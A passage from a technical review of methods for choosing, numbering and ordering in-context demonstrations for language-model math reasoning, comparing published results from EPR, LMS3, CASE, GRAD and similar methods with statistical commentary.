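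AdaptMI+ beat the fixed prompt in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 6 points. Part of this gain comes from checking the first answer and retrying, regardless of which examples are used. The GSM8K scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B imply that the rule flagged about 48.5% of the questions. AdaptMI's accuracy is then 0.485 × 48.0 + 0.515 × 96.3 = 72.9%, as reported. Retrying the flagged questions with random examples would have given about 72.0%, and not retrying gave 71.5%, so skill matching accounts for roughly 0.9 of the 1.4 points. Matching should account for a larger share on MATH, where the difficult questions gained more from it.

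Compared with the vote of five, AdaptMI+ did slightly better on MATH with four of the models and clearly better with Llama 3.2 3B. On GSM8K it did better with two models, worse with two and the same with one. It also needs an 8B judge, which is bigger than any of the models it helps, and GPT-4o-mini for the labels.

Llama 3.2 1B is an exception to the idea that matching helps on difficult questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K drops from 26.8% to 23.2% with AdaptMI, and the whole drop comes from questions the model was already struggling with, because AdaptMI changes nothing on the easy ones. A model this weak may not be able to follow a new worked solution well enough to benefit from it.

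## Scoring examples with the model that will answer

Skill-matched examples helped most of the models that He and colleagues tested on difficult questions but hurt Llama 3.2 1B. This suggests defining a demonstration as relevant to a given model if it raises that model's chance of answering the query correctly. PromptPG and RetICL already used this idea, since their rewards came from the answers of GPT-3 and Codex.

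Measuring that chance requires the correct answer, which is known for the problems in the pool but not for a new query. Most of the methods below therefore collect the model's results on problems with known answers and use them to predict which examples will help with a new query.

### Labels from the model's own probabilities

The standard recipe comes from Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*. Their method, EPR (Efficient Prompt Retrieval), has five steps:

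1. The program takes a training problem x with its known output y. BM25 shortlists the 50 other training problems whose outputs share the most words with y.
2. A scoring model reads each candidate e, then x, and computes P(y | e, x), the probability it gives to the correct output.
3. The five candidates with the highest probabilities become positive examples for x, and the five with the lowest become negative examples.
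4. Two BERT encoders, one for queries and one for solved problems, learn from these labels. Training increases the dot product between x and its positive examples and reduces it for the negative ones.
5. For a new query, the program retrieves the solved problems with the largest dot products and fits as many as it can into the prompt, the closest one last.

The shortlist keeps the amount of computation manageable. With 44,000 training problems, scoring every pair would take 1.9 billion runs of the scoring model, compared with 2.2 million for scoring 50 candidates per problem.

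Suppose that Mara's shelf problem is a training problem with the known solution "30 ÷ 5 = 6", and that the shortlist holds the four pool problems from the nearest-neighbour example. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its parts. In this invented example, the model gives each of the three numbers a probability of 0.9 after any demonstration, and only its probability for the division sign varies.

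| Candidate | Cosine with Mara's problem | P("÷") | P(whole solution) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mara's books, 30 + 5 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.9³ = 0.15 |
| Library shelves, 48 ÷ 8 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.9³ = 0.62 |
| Gardener's cans, 84 ÷ 7 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.9³ = 0.58 |
| Train journey, 60 × 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.9³ = 0.22 |

With one positive and one negative example, the library problem is the positive and the addition problem about books, which is closest in wording, is the negative. The encoders learn from such pairs with the same kind of loss as the graph retriever, using the candidates for the other problems in the batch as further negatives.

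EPR is now mainly of historical interest, and Rubin and colleagues did not test it on mathematics. They used three datasets in which the task is to convert sentences into formal representations. In BREAK, the task is to split a question into steps, and in MTOP and SMCalFlow it is to translate requests to a digital assistant into a kind of code. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, did both the scoring and the answering.

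| Demonstrations | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Scored with the query's true output | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

The last row is an upper bound for EPR, because it applies step 2 to the test query itself. EPR falls 7 to 19 points short of it because it predicts the score from the query's wording.

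Much of EPR's success came from copying. On MTOP, 84.5% of the outputs had the same structure as an output in the prompt, and accuracy was 71.6% on these and 23.4% on the rest. A GSM8K solution is several sentences of prose, so P(y | e, x) would also depend on style. A demonstration written like the stored solution could raise this probability without making the correct final answer more likely.

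### A condition for when a demonstration helps

*What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) starts from the observation that demonstrations can do harm. (This Liu is not the Liu of the 2021 GPT-3 study.) Given one demonstration, Llama 3 8B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on 1.8% to 35% of the problems they had solved without any, depending on the model and dataset. The paper derives a condition under which a demonstration reduces the prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

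Let q and h be the vectors that represent the query and the demonstration inside the answering model, where h covers both the problem and its solution. An attention layer has matrices W_Q and W_K, which determine how much weight each token gets, and W_V, which produces the content that the weights multiply. With d as the length of the vectors, the two central quantities are

Sim(X) = ‖q − W_KᵀW_Q h‖ and Stab(X) = ‖W_V h‖ / √d.

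Sim(X), the "LLM-oriented semantic similarity", is actually a distance, so a small value means that the demonstration X is close to the query in the model's representation. If W_KᵀW_Q were the identity matrix, it would be the straight-line distance between two embeddings. A small value is also better for Stab(X), the "inference stability". Liu and colleagues interpret Stab(X) as the length of the loss gradient on the demonstration, so a small value would mean that the model already predicts the demonstration well.

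The theorem says that adding X reduces the loss on the query if

r · ‖∇L(q)‖ > Sim(X) · (Stab(X) + μC).

Here ∇L(q) is the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the weights. The factor r, between 0 and 1, is the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). The constant μ limits how fast the gradient can change, and C = ‖W_V q/√d‖ · ‖W_K q‖ · ‖q‖ depends only on the query. With k demonstrations, the left side is multiplied by k and the right side becomes a sum over the demonstrations.

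If the model already predicts the right answer with confidence, ∇L(q) is close to zero and hardly any demonstration can meet the condition. This fits He and colleagues' finding that skill-matched examples help on difficult questions but not on easy ones. The sum for k demonstrations also implies that each can be chosen separately, so the theory does not penalize repetition among them.

The proof has four steps:

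1. It removes the softmax from the attention formula. The layer's output for the query then splits into a part due to the query alone and an added part, (W_V h/√d)(W_K h)ᵀq, due to the demonstration.
2. The added part has the same form as the change that one training step on the demonstration would make to a linear function. In this analogy, W_V h/√d is the gradient, which is where Stab comes from.
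3. An influence function, a formula from statistics, estimates how adding a training example z changes the loss on q. The change is −(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the Hessian and n is the size of the pre-training set.
4. The loss therefore falls if ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) is positive. This is always so when z equals q and the gradient is not zero. As z moves away from q, the two gradients can diverge, and the inequality gives a distance within which the product must still be positive.

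The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly and that the Hessian is positive definite, so the loss curves upward in every direction. It covers a single attention layer without softmax, while real models stack dozens of layers with softmax. It also assumes that the linear function's starting weights are the ones that minimize the loss over all the pre-training data. But the starting weights are computed from q, so they change with every query, while the minimizing weights stay the same.

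The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a demonstration that fails it may still help. Liu and colleagues say that such examples will have a negative effect, but this does not follow. They do not check the inequality on a real model, because μ and C are unknown and the gradient takes a lot of computation. The theorem is better read as motivation for a scoring rule, and the evidence for the rule has to come from experiments.

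### LMS3

The scoring rule, LMS3, is

Score(X) = Sim(X) · Stab(X),

and the k demonstrations with the lowest scores are candidates for the prompt. (One sentence in the paper says to take the highest, but the derivation minimizes both factors.) Adding the two factors would require a weight tuned for each model and dataset, and multiplying them avoids this.

LMS3 then ranks the whole pool by Sim and rejects any candidate that is not among the λ percent closest to the query. If it rejects them all, the model answers zero-shot. Suppose demonstration A has Sim 2 and Stab 6, and B has Sim 3 and Stab 3. B has the better score, 9 against 12. But if only demonstrations with a Sim below 2.5 are in the closest 1%, LMS3 rejects B and, in a one-shot prompt, uses no demonstration. In one actual case, the best-scoring demonstration ranked at 1.19% when λ was 1%. LMS3 rejected it and the model answered correctly,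 whereas demonstrations from two other methods led to wrong answers.

The table gives accuracy with at most one demonstration. The fourth row takes the best of ten other methods separately for each column.

| | Llama 2 13B: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH | Llama 3 8B: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 83.5 | 41.4 | 9.6 | 95.1 | 82.0 | 32.4 |
| Random | 81.6 | 40.5 | 9.0 | 95.1 | 81.3 | 33.0 |
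| Nearest by BGE-M3 embedding | 81.8 | 40.7 | 10.0 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 34.0 |
| Best of ten other methods | 83.9 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 96.5 | 82.1 | 34.6 |
| LMS3 | 85.4 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 35.3 |

LMS3 had the highest score in every column and beat zero-shot prompting by 1.5 to 3.3 points. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, all five methods based on text similarity scored below zero-shot. Liu and colleagues mark most of LMS3's leads as statistically significant, but their test probably accounts only for variation between runs. On 1,319 GSM8K questions, the 1.7-point gain with Llama 3 is little more than one unpaired standard error. The 2.8-point gain with Llama 2 on MATH is much more reliable if the test used all 5,000 problems.

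Some of these gains come from LMS3's option to answer without a demonstration. With λ at 100%, which turns rejection off, LMS3 sometimes scored below zero-shot, and the best λ was generally no more than 10%. The ten methods it was compared with had to use a demonstration for every query. Giving them the same option would show how much of LMS3's lead comes from its score.

With two to four demonstrations, LMS3 stayed ahead on Llama 3, but on GSM8K nearly every method lost accuracy after three.

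### Sampling the model's feedback with a bandit

A more direct approach is to test prompts on questions with known answers and see which prompts work. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick five demonstrations from GSM8K's training set, so the search can test only a tiny fraction of them. This resembles what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of many slot machines with unknown payouts in as few pulls as possible. Here each "arm" is a set of five demonstrations, a pull means having the model answer some validation questions with that set in the prompt, and the payout is the share it answers correctly.

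*Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V et al., 2025) introduces CASE, which looks for the ten best sets of demonstrations. It predicts a set's accuracy as a weighted sum of its demonstrations' average similarities to the validation questions. Because sets share demonstrations, testing one set with the model also improves the predictions for untested sets.

CASE keeps a current top ten and a shortlist of five challengers, which it refreshes with randomly sampled sets. In each round, it pulls the arm that most reduces the uncertainty about whether a challenger should replace one of the top ten. The gap index of a challenger s and a current favourite b is

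B(s, b) = (predicted accuracy of s) − (predicted accuracy of b) + uncertainty.

The search stops when the largest such index is at most 0.1. If the predicted accuracy is 0.60 for s and 0.65 for b, and the uncertainty is 0.20, the index is 0.15 and the search continues. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.12, the index is 0.07 and the search can stop.

On GSM8K, this took 480 model calls (24 pulls of 20 questions each), while EXPLORA, an earlier bandit method, took 3,619. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 79.9% with CASE's demonstrations, 77.9% with EXPLORA's, 67.8% with random ones and 53.1% with nearest neighbours. But the same model scored 80.8% with random demonstrations in the GraphIC experiments, so CASE's large lead over random selection may be due to the set-up. Purohit and colleagues used settings that penalize repeated words, which may interfere with arithmetic because it often repeats numbers.

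CASE finds sets that work well on average. *Efficient Dynamic Exemplar Selection for NLP and Reasoning Tasks* (Levi, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, develops CASE Rank, which chooses a set for each query. CASE Rank replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network that learns to rank sets. The network's input is the average embedding of the five demonstrations plus the embedding of the query.

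The bandit chooses which set the model tries next, and the result joins the network's training data. To estimate its uncertainty, CASE Rank runs the network with random parts switched off and measures how much the scores vary. When the bandit stops, the trained network can rank sets for any new query without further calls to the language model. Llama 3.2 3B gave these results:

| Method | GSM8K, 300 problems | AQuA, 254 problems |
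| --- | --- | --- |
| CASE, the same for every query | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| CASE, run again for each query | 70.0 | 36.4 |
| Best ranking network trained on random sets | 72.2 | 45.7 |
| CASE Rank | 73.6 | 51.2 |

The 3.6-point lead over the second row on GSM8K is about one standard error. The 14.8-point lead on AQuA is more than three standard errors, but CASE Rank's lead there over the best ranking network is only 14 questions. The table has no row for random selection, but in tests by He and colleagues the same model scored 76.2% on GSM8K with five random demonstrations, so there is little sign that CASE Rank beats random selection on that dataset.

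The training signal for GSM8K was also poor. Levi graded the model's final answer by its text similarity to the correct one, so a wrong answer of 169 scored almost as high as the right answer, 163. On AQuA, the grader compared whole written solutions, and Levi suggests this is why the gain was larger there.

### Training a model to write the demonstrations

The generator in *GRAD*, which writes its own short demonstrations for each query, learns from the answering model's results. The answering model stays frozen and solves the query in at most 256 tokens. The generator's reward is

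R = 1/(1 + L) + A + n/2.

L is the average negative log probability that the answering model gives to the tokens of the correct answer. A is 1 if the final answer is right and complete, and 0 otherwise. The last term adds 0.5 for each of the n demonstrations, but drops to zero if there are more than four. A right answer with two demonstrations and a probability of 0.8 per token scores 0.82 + 1 + 1 = 2.82. Two more demonstrations would add 1 point, as much as turning a wrong answer into a right one. The reward therefore favours many short examples even when they do not help, and no term measures whether their solutions are correct.

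This worked well on one GSM8K query, where the task is to find the total price of a $40 sandwich and another that costs three times as much. Given two retrieved problems about restaurant bills, the model divided by three instead of multiplying and answered 53.33. The generator instead wrote a problem about a $3 coffee and a cake at three times the price, and a similar one about a notebook and pencils. With these examples, the model correctly answered 160.

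Each cell below gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on five subject categories of MathQA. The same base model generated the demonstrations and answered the query.

| Demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.9 / 44.8 | 78.2 / 44.0 | 72.8 / 27.7 |
| Two retrieved by similarity | 83.6 / 43.8 | 76.8 / 40.7 | 83.9 / 37.5 |
| Written by the untrained model | 85.8 / 49.7 | 75.7 / 40.0 | 84.1 / 43.8 |
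| GRAD | 84.3 / 54.7 | 78.9 / 45.1 | 90.9 / 57.0 |

On GSM8K, the two smaller models gained less than a point over zero-shot, while the 14B model gained 18 points. Surprisingly, the 14B model did much worse than the 7B model without demonstrations, probably because the 256-token limit cut off long solutions. If so, short demonstrations would help by teaching the model to be brief. Retrieval did not show its usual large gain on MathQA, probably because its pool of about 1,800 problems came mostly from other collections and held few near-duplicates.

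### Cost and transfer to other models

The selectors differ widely in how many model calls they need before the first query:

| Selector | Before use | Extra work per query | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPR | 2.2 million scorings for 44,000 problems | A small encoder | Probabilities of a given text |
| LMS3 | 7,473 encodings for GSM8K | One encoding by the language model | Internal vectors and weights |
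| CASE | 480 answers for GSM8K | None | Answers |
| CASE Rank | 17,500 graded answers, plus the bandit's pulls | A small ranking network | Answers |
| GRAD | About 15 hours on four GPUs for one pass | Writing up to 300 tokens | Probabilities of the answer |

The figure for CASE Rank assumes that its initial training set is as large as the one Levi describes for the other ranking networks, which has 35 questions with 500 sets each. PromptPG needed up to 4,800 calls and RetICL up to 250,000. Scoring or encoding takes less compute than answering, since the model only reads text and writes none. CASE also uses the same prompt for every query, so a provider can process it once and reuse the result.

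Scoring is easier to justify if a smaller model can do it for a larger one. Rubin and colleagues tested this by scoring with GPT-Neo and answering with GPT-3, Codex and GPT-J (6B parameters). EPR still beat BM25 by 5 to 11 points on all three datasets. On BREAK, letting the answering model do its own scoring changed GPT-J's accuracy from 31.5% to 33.6% and Codex's from 29.5% to 29.3%. With 1,000 questions, both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

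Liu and colleagues gave demonstrations that LMS3 had chosen with Llama 3 8B to two stronger models:

| | ChatGPT: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH | GPT-4: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 90.6 | 80.0 | 48.2 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 75.8 |
| Random | 85.8 | 83.9 | 50.3 | 97.6 | 94.6 | 70.2 |
| LMS3, chosen with Llama 3 8B | 90.9 | 86.2 | 51.7 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 75.2 |

LMS3 beat random selection in all six columns, though by only 1.5 points with GPT-4 on GSM8K. On MATH, every selection method lowered GPT-4's accuracy. LMS3 lowered it the least, perhaps because it left some queries without a demonstration.

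CASE's results with GPT-3.5-turbo were also a transfer, because Mistral 7B had chosen the demonstrations. With Llama 2 7B choosing, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 77.8% on GSM8K instead of 79.9%. In *GRAD*, trained generators with 3 and 7 billion parameters wrote demonstrations for Qwen2.5-14B. It scored 51.2% and 54.1% on MathQA with these, compared with 43.8% when the untrained 14B model wrote them and 57.0% when the trained one did. (The GSM8K scores in that comparison are identical to those for another test set, so they are probably a copying error.)

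These results weaken the case for tailoring demonstrations to one model, since demonstrations that help a small model mostly help larger ones too. The main contrary evidence comes from Levi, who found smaller gains when Mistral 7B answered. On AQuA, CASE Rank led the next-best method by only 0.6 points with Mistral. Levi attributes this to each model responding best to its own style of reasoning and prompt format. Training the ranking network separately on each model's feedback, then swapping the networks between models, would test this directly.

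## Number, order, variety and difficulty of the examples

EPR and LMS3 score each demonstration separately and fill the prompt with the highest-scoring ones, so they can select two nearly identical problems. For example, the query about Nadia, who buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7, needs a multiplication and a subtraction. If the two highest-scoring problems are both about buying boxes of crayons, the second only repeats the multiplication. A lower-scoring problem about selling rolls would add the subtraction.

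Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, tested whether mixing operations in the demonstrations helps on GSM8K problems that need both addition and multiplication. The demonstrations used only addition, only multiplication, or half of each. With GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), accuracy was 50.3% with addition only, 50.1% with multiplication only and 52.0% with the mixture. The mixture also did best with three weaker models, but across all four models it beat the better single-operation prompt by at most 1.7 points.

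### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance is a rule from 1998 for re-ranking search results, which Ye and colleagues applied to demonstrations. It builds the prompt one problem at a time. If T is the set already chosen, the next demonstration is the pool problem p with the highest value of

λ · S(q, p) − (1 − λ) · max S(p, t), with the maximum over all t in T.

S is any measure of text similarity. The first term rewards closeness to the query q, and the second penalizes closeness to the most similar problem already in the prompt. When λ = 1, the rule is ordinary nearest-neighbour retrieval.

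Suppose that the pool for Nadia's query has three problems, with these invented similarities:

| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A | Second-round score, λ = 0.5 | Second-round score, λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: Omar buys 5 boxes of 10 crayons. How many crayons does he have? | 0.90 | | | |
| B: Lena buys 4 boxes of 12 crayons. How many crayons does she have? | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 | 0.704 − 0.19 = 0.514 |
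| C: A baker has 24 rolls and sells 9. How many are left? | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 | 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42 |

The first round has no penalty, so the rule selects A. In the second round, it selects C if λ = 0.5, and the prompt then shows both operations. If λ = 0.8, it selects B, as nearest-neighbour retrieval would.

Ye and colleagues chose eight demonstrations from pools of 512 GSM8K training problems. With Codex, random selection scored 64.6%, nearest neighbours 66.7% and maximal marginal relevance 68.2%. With text-davinci-002 the scores were 48.8%, 51.0% and 52.0%. Maximal marginal relevance beat nearest neighbours by a small margin for all three models and both similarity measures tested. Its accuracy depends on λ, the weight given to similarity to the query. Codex reached 68.2% at λ = 0.5 and 0.6, but only 66.9% at 0.8 and 66.8% at 0.4. At λ = 0, where selection ignores the query,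 it scored 63.5%.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process assigns a probability to a whole set of examples, in proportion to the determinant of the table of their similarities. For two examples with similarity s, the table has 1s on the diagonal and s in the other two cells, so the determinant is

1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s².

If each example is an arrow of length 1, this is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two arrows span. Arrows that point almost the same way span almost no area, so a set with two near-copies is very improbable. To include relevance, the method multiplies each arrow's length by its example's similarity r to the query, and the determinant becomes r₁² r₂² (1 − s²). For A and B above, this is 0.81 × 0.77 × 0.10 = 0.06. For A and C, it is 0.81 × 0.36 × 0.91 = 0.27, so this method also ranks the pair with different operations higher.

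With more than two examples, the determinant depends on every pairwise similarity, whereas maximal marginal relevance uses only a candidate's similarity to the closest example already chosen. Finding the best set exactly takes too much computation for large pools, so programs add one example at a time.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023; a different Ye) combined this with EPR's training method in *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*. Their method, CEIL, uses a language model to score 50 sets of 16 demonstrations for each training problem, then trains the encoders so that better sets get larger determinants. None of the 12 datasets used to test it contains math word problems.

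The same is true of TopicK (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*). A small network estimates how much the query needs each topic and how well a candidate covers it. The candidate's score is the sum over topics of need × coverage / (the model's zero-shot accuracy on that topic), so topics on which the model is less accurate count for more. After each choice, a candidate's score counts only the coverage it would add. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.3% with nearest neighbours, 57.8% with CEIL and 60.5% with TopicK. Skill labels like those of Didolkar and colleagues could serve as the topics for mathematics, but this is untested.

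### Choosing the longest solutions

Complexity-based selection ignores the query and picks the eight pool problems whose solutions have the most steps. Fu and colleagues, who proposed it, counted each line of a solution as a step. Their 2022 results are now history, since they come from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and Codex:

| Eight fixed demonstrations | Average steps (GSM8K) | GSM8K, GPT-3 | GSM8K, Codex | MathQA, GPT-3 | MathQA, Codex |
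| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written by Wei and colleagues | 3.4 | 48.1 | 61.0 | 30.1 | 29.3 |
| Random from the training set | 2.8 | 49.7 | 60.4 | 34.8 | 40.5 |
| Most steps | 9.0 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 36.0 | 47.3 |

Fu and colleagues emphasize an 18-point gain over the hand-written prompt with Codex on MathQA, but using randomly chosen MathQA problems as examples was enough to gain 11.2 of those points. On GSM8K, the gains over random selection were 5.7 and 6.2 points, each about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

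A longer solution also makes the prompt longer. To separate the effects of solution length and prompt length, Fu and colleagues compared eight GSM8K problems of nine steps with 24 problems of three steps, so both prompts had 72 steps. Accuracy was 58.5% with the eight long problems and 51% with the 24 short ones. This suggests that the length of each solution caused the improvement, but with 200 questions the gap is only 1.5 standard errors. On the same 200 questions, changing "Q:" to "Question:" in the prompt added 4 points, so GPT-3 was also sensitive to trivial formatting changes.

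The paper gives conflicting accounts of which questions benefit. According to its text, the gain is on questions with few steps, but according to the caption of its GSM8K chart, it is on questions with many. A smaller model, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, showed no gain on GSM8K, scoring 21.0% with both complex and random demonstrations. In the RetICL experiments, choosing the demonstrations with the most complex solutions did worse than random selection on GSM8K, though those experiments used two demonstrations instead of eight.

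The problems with the longest solutions may all be of one kind. *Synthetic Prompting* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorts the pool into eight clusters by embedding and takes the problem whose solution has the most steps from each. Auto-CoT also takes one problem per cluster, but it favors short, typical ones because nobody has checked their solutions.

Shao and colleagues start from two or four solved problems and have text-davinci-003 write the rest of the pool. The model receives a topic word and a target number of steps, writes a solution as a Python program, and then writes a question to fit it. Writing the solution first matters. When the model wrote the question directly, only 37.5% of the selected demonstrations were correct, compared with 100% for the full method. The model then solves each new question three times, and the program discards it unless at least two answers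 agree. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for six ways of choosing eight demonstrations from this pool:

| Selection | Two starting problems | Four starting problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Nearest to each cluster's centre | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Most similar to the query | 72.9 | 74.0 |
| Most similar to the query in each cluster | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Most steps | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| Most steps in each cluster | 74.7 | 75.3 |

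The last rule scores 1.3 and 2.2 points higher than random selection, and 0.6 and 1.0 points higher than simply choosing the examples with the most steps. Any of these gaps could be due to chance. When Shao and colleagues selected from GSM8K's own training set instead, choosing the examples with the most steps scored 77.0% with and without clusters, so variety across clusters did not improve accuracy there.

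### From one demonstration to two hundred

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, gave Codex one of Wei and colleagues' eight demonstrations, chosen at random for each query. Codex scored about 52% on GSM8K, compared with about 60% when given all eight. They describe such losses as slight, but a drop of about eight points on 1,319 questions is about four standard errors.

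Chen and colleagues also found that at least one of the eight demonstrations, used alone, led to the right answer for 83% of the GSM8K queries. Like the 98% bound in the RetICL paper, this figure includes queries solved by luck. A second finding has the same weakness. Accuracy fell when they started from a single demonstration that had led to the right answer and added others that had also done so. It rose when they started from one that had failed and added more failures. They attribute this to interference between demonstrations. But the first series starts at 100% by construction and the second at 0%, so if changing the prompt affected accuracy at all, it could only lower it in the first series and raise it in the second.

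Later tests on GSM8K showed little benefit from more than a handful of demonstrations. In Yan and colleagues' experiment with random demonstrations, Llama 3 8B did best with two, and nearly every method in the LMS3 comparison lost accuracy after three. Ordinary word problems use arithmetic that the model learned in training, but more demonstrations help when they contain something the model cannot already know. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on arithmetic with altered rules, which they have to infer from the demonstrations. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved until about 32 demonstrations, while Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned nothing from them.

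Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tested up to 200 demonstrations with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of their four main test sets was GSM Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems. As the number of demonstrations grew, random selection approached the accuracy of choosing the most similar problems. Each further problem retrieved by similarity resembles the query less. GSM Plus has several versions of each original problem, so if the pool also came from GSM Plus, as their procedure for datasets without a training set implies, it held near-duplicates of most queries. That would favour similarity-based selection in short prompts.

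They propose a compromise that uses 20 similar problems and fills the rest of the prompt with a fixed set. As with CASE's prompt, a provider can store and reuse the fixed part, which saves most of the computation. Attention takes up most of the computation and grows with the square of the prompt's length. If each demonstration and the query count as one unit, a fresh prompt with 200 demonstrations requires 201² ≈ 40,400 comparisons. With 180 stored demonstrations, the 21 new units attend to the stored ones and to each other, which requires 21 × 180 + 21² ≈ 4,200 comparisons, about a tenth as many. Across the four sets, the compromise consistently beat random selection and matched or beat the best alternative.

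### The order of a few demonstrations

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an early experiment by Yao Lu and colleagues (2022), who tried all 24 orders of four labelled examples. Accuracy varied with the order, and an order that worked well for one model did not work well for others. The survey also reports that models tend to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. This bias matters when the answer is one of a few labels, but much less when it is a number that differs from problem to problem.

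Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effects of order and selection. For each of eight collections, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten different orders, and tested all 100 prompts on 500 questions. They used 15 models, namely GPT-5 nano and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy in points, averaged over the models:

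| | Same examples, different orders | Different examples, same order rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MATH | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Five classification sets, range | 1.7 to 2.7 | 2.1 to 3.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the order of examples matters about as much as their selection. This is truer of the classification datasets than of the math datasets, where selection had 1.3 to 1.6 times the effect of order. Across all the datasets, GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to selection (2.0). A spread of 1.4 points on GSM8K is 7 questions out of 500, and a difference that small can arise even if no order is better than another.

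They also searched for good orders by testing up to 128 of them on separate development questions, and about 250 questions were enough. The best order for GSM8K did no better than an average one on MATH, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because they define an order as a rearrangement of the examples' alphabetical list, so using the same order with different examples puts unrelated problems in each position.

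Ye and colleagues' test with Codex suggests that selection matters more for math. GSM8K accuracy, averaged over five random orders, was 65.4% with random examples, 68.6% with nearest neighbours and 69.4% with maximal marginal relevance. A simple alternative to searching is to sort the demonstrations by number of solving steps, fewest first, as *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) does.

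### Many worked solutions in one prompt

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, which Chung and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, studies the number and order of worked examples together, using up to 128 of them. The reasoning tasks are math problems from GSM8K and MATH and questions about detective novels from DetectiveQA. The comparison tasks are classification tasks, such as sorting bank messages. Four of the models do not write long reasoning before answering (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters). Four are reasoning models (Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1).

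Adding demonstrations steadily improved results on classification. On the reasoning tasks, the first four models gave unstable results and often got worse, and even the 70B model lost accuracy, but the reasoning models improved. On the geometry problems from MATH, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 demonstrations, 65.8% with 32, 65.1% with 64 and 73.1% with 128, so the whole gain came from the last doubling. It also wrote 24% less reasoning with 128 demonstrations than with 16.

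Chung and colleagues argue that the reasoning models learn a procedure from the demonstrations. To test this, they replaced the working in every solution with that of the first demonstration and kept the questions and final answers. With 128 demonstrations, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B. These drops amount to 12 and 6 of the 479 geometry questions and could be due to chance. Their small size is more notable, because shuffling the working had lowered GPT-3's accuracy on MultiArith by 48 points.

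Retrieving examples by text similarity failed on these tasks for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. This suggests that long prompts don't work by giving the model a close match to copy, since the most similar problems would then have helped most. Chung and colleagues instead propose two principles for choosing and ordering the examples.

The first is that a demonstration should be easy for the model to follow. They compared MATH's own solutions with solutions that the answering model had written. For the Qwen3 models they took the first solution the model produced, right or wrong. For the other two they deliberately used solutions with wrong answers. Accuracy, averaged over five random orders, was:

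| Model and problems | Demonstrations | MATH's solutions | The model's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 16 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| | 128 | 91.2 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 16 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| | 128 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry, wrong answers | 16 | 23.6 | 35.6 |
| | 90 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry, wrong answers | 16 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| | 90 | 57.4 | 59.5 |

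The model's own solutions did better than MATH's in every row of the table, even when they were wrong. One possible explanation is that they let the model keep its usual way of writing, while MATH's terse solutions lead it to skip steps. The table has no zero-shot row, so we can't tell whether the model's own solutions help or only do less harm than MATH's. Solutions by a stronger model gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B did better with the 14B model's solutions than with its own at 16 and 32 demonstrations, and worse at 64 and 128.

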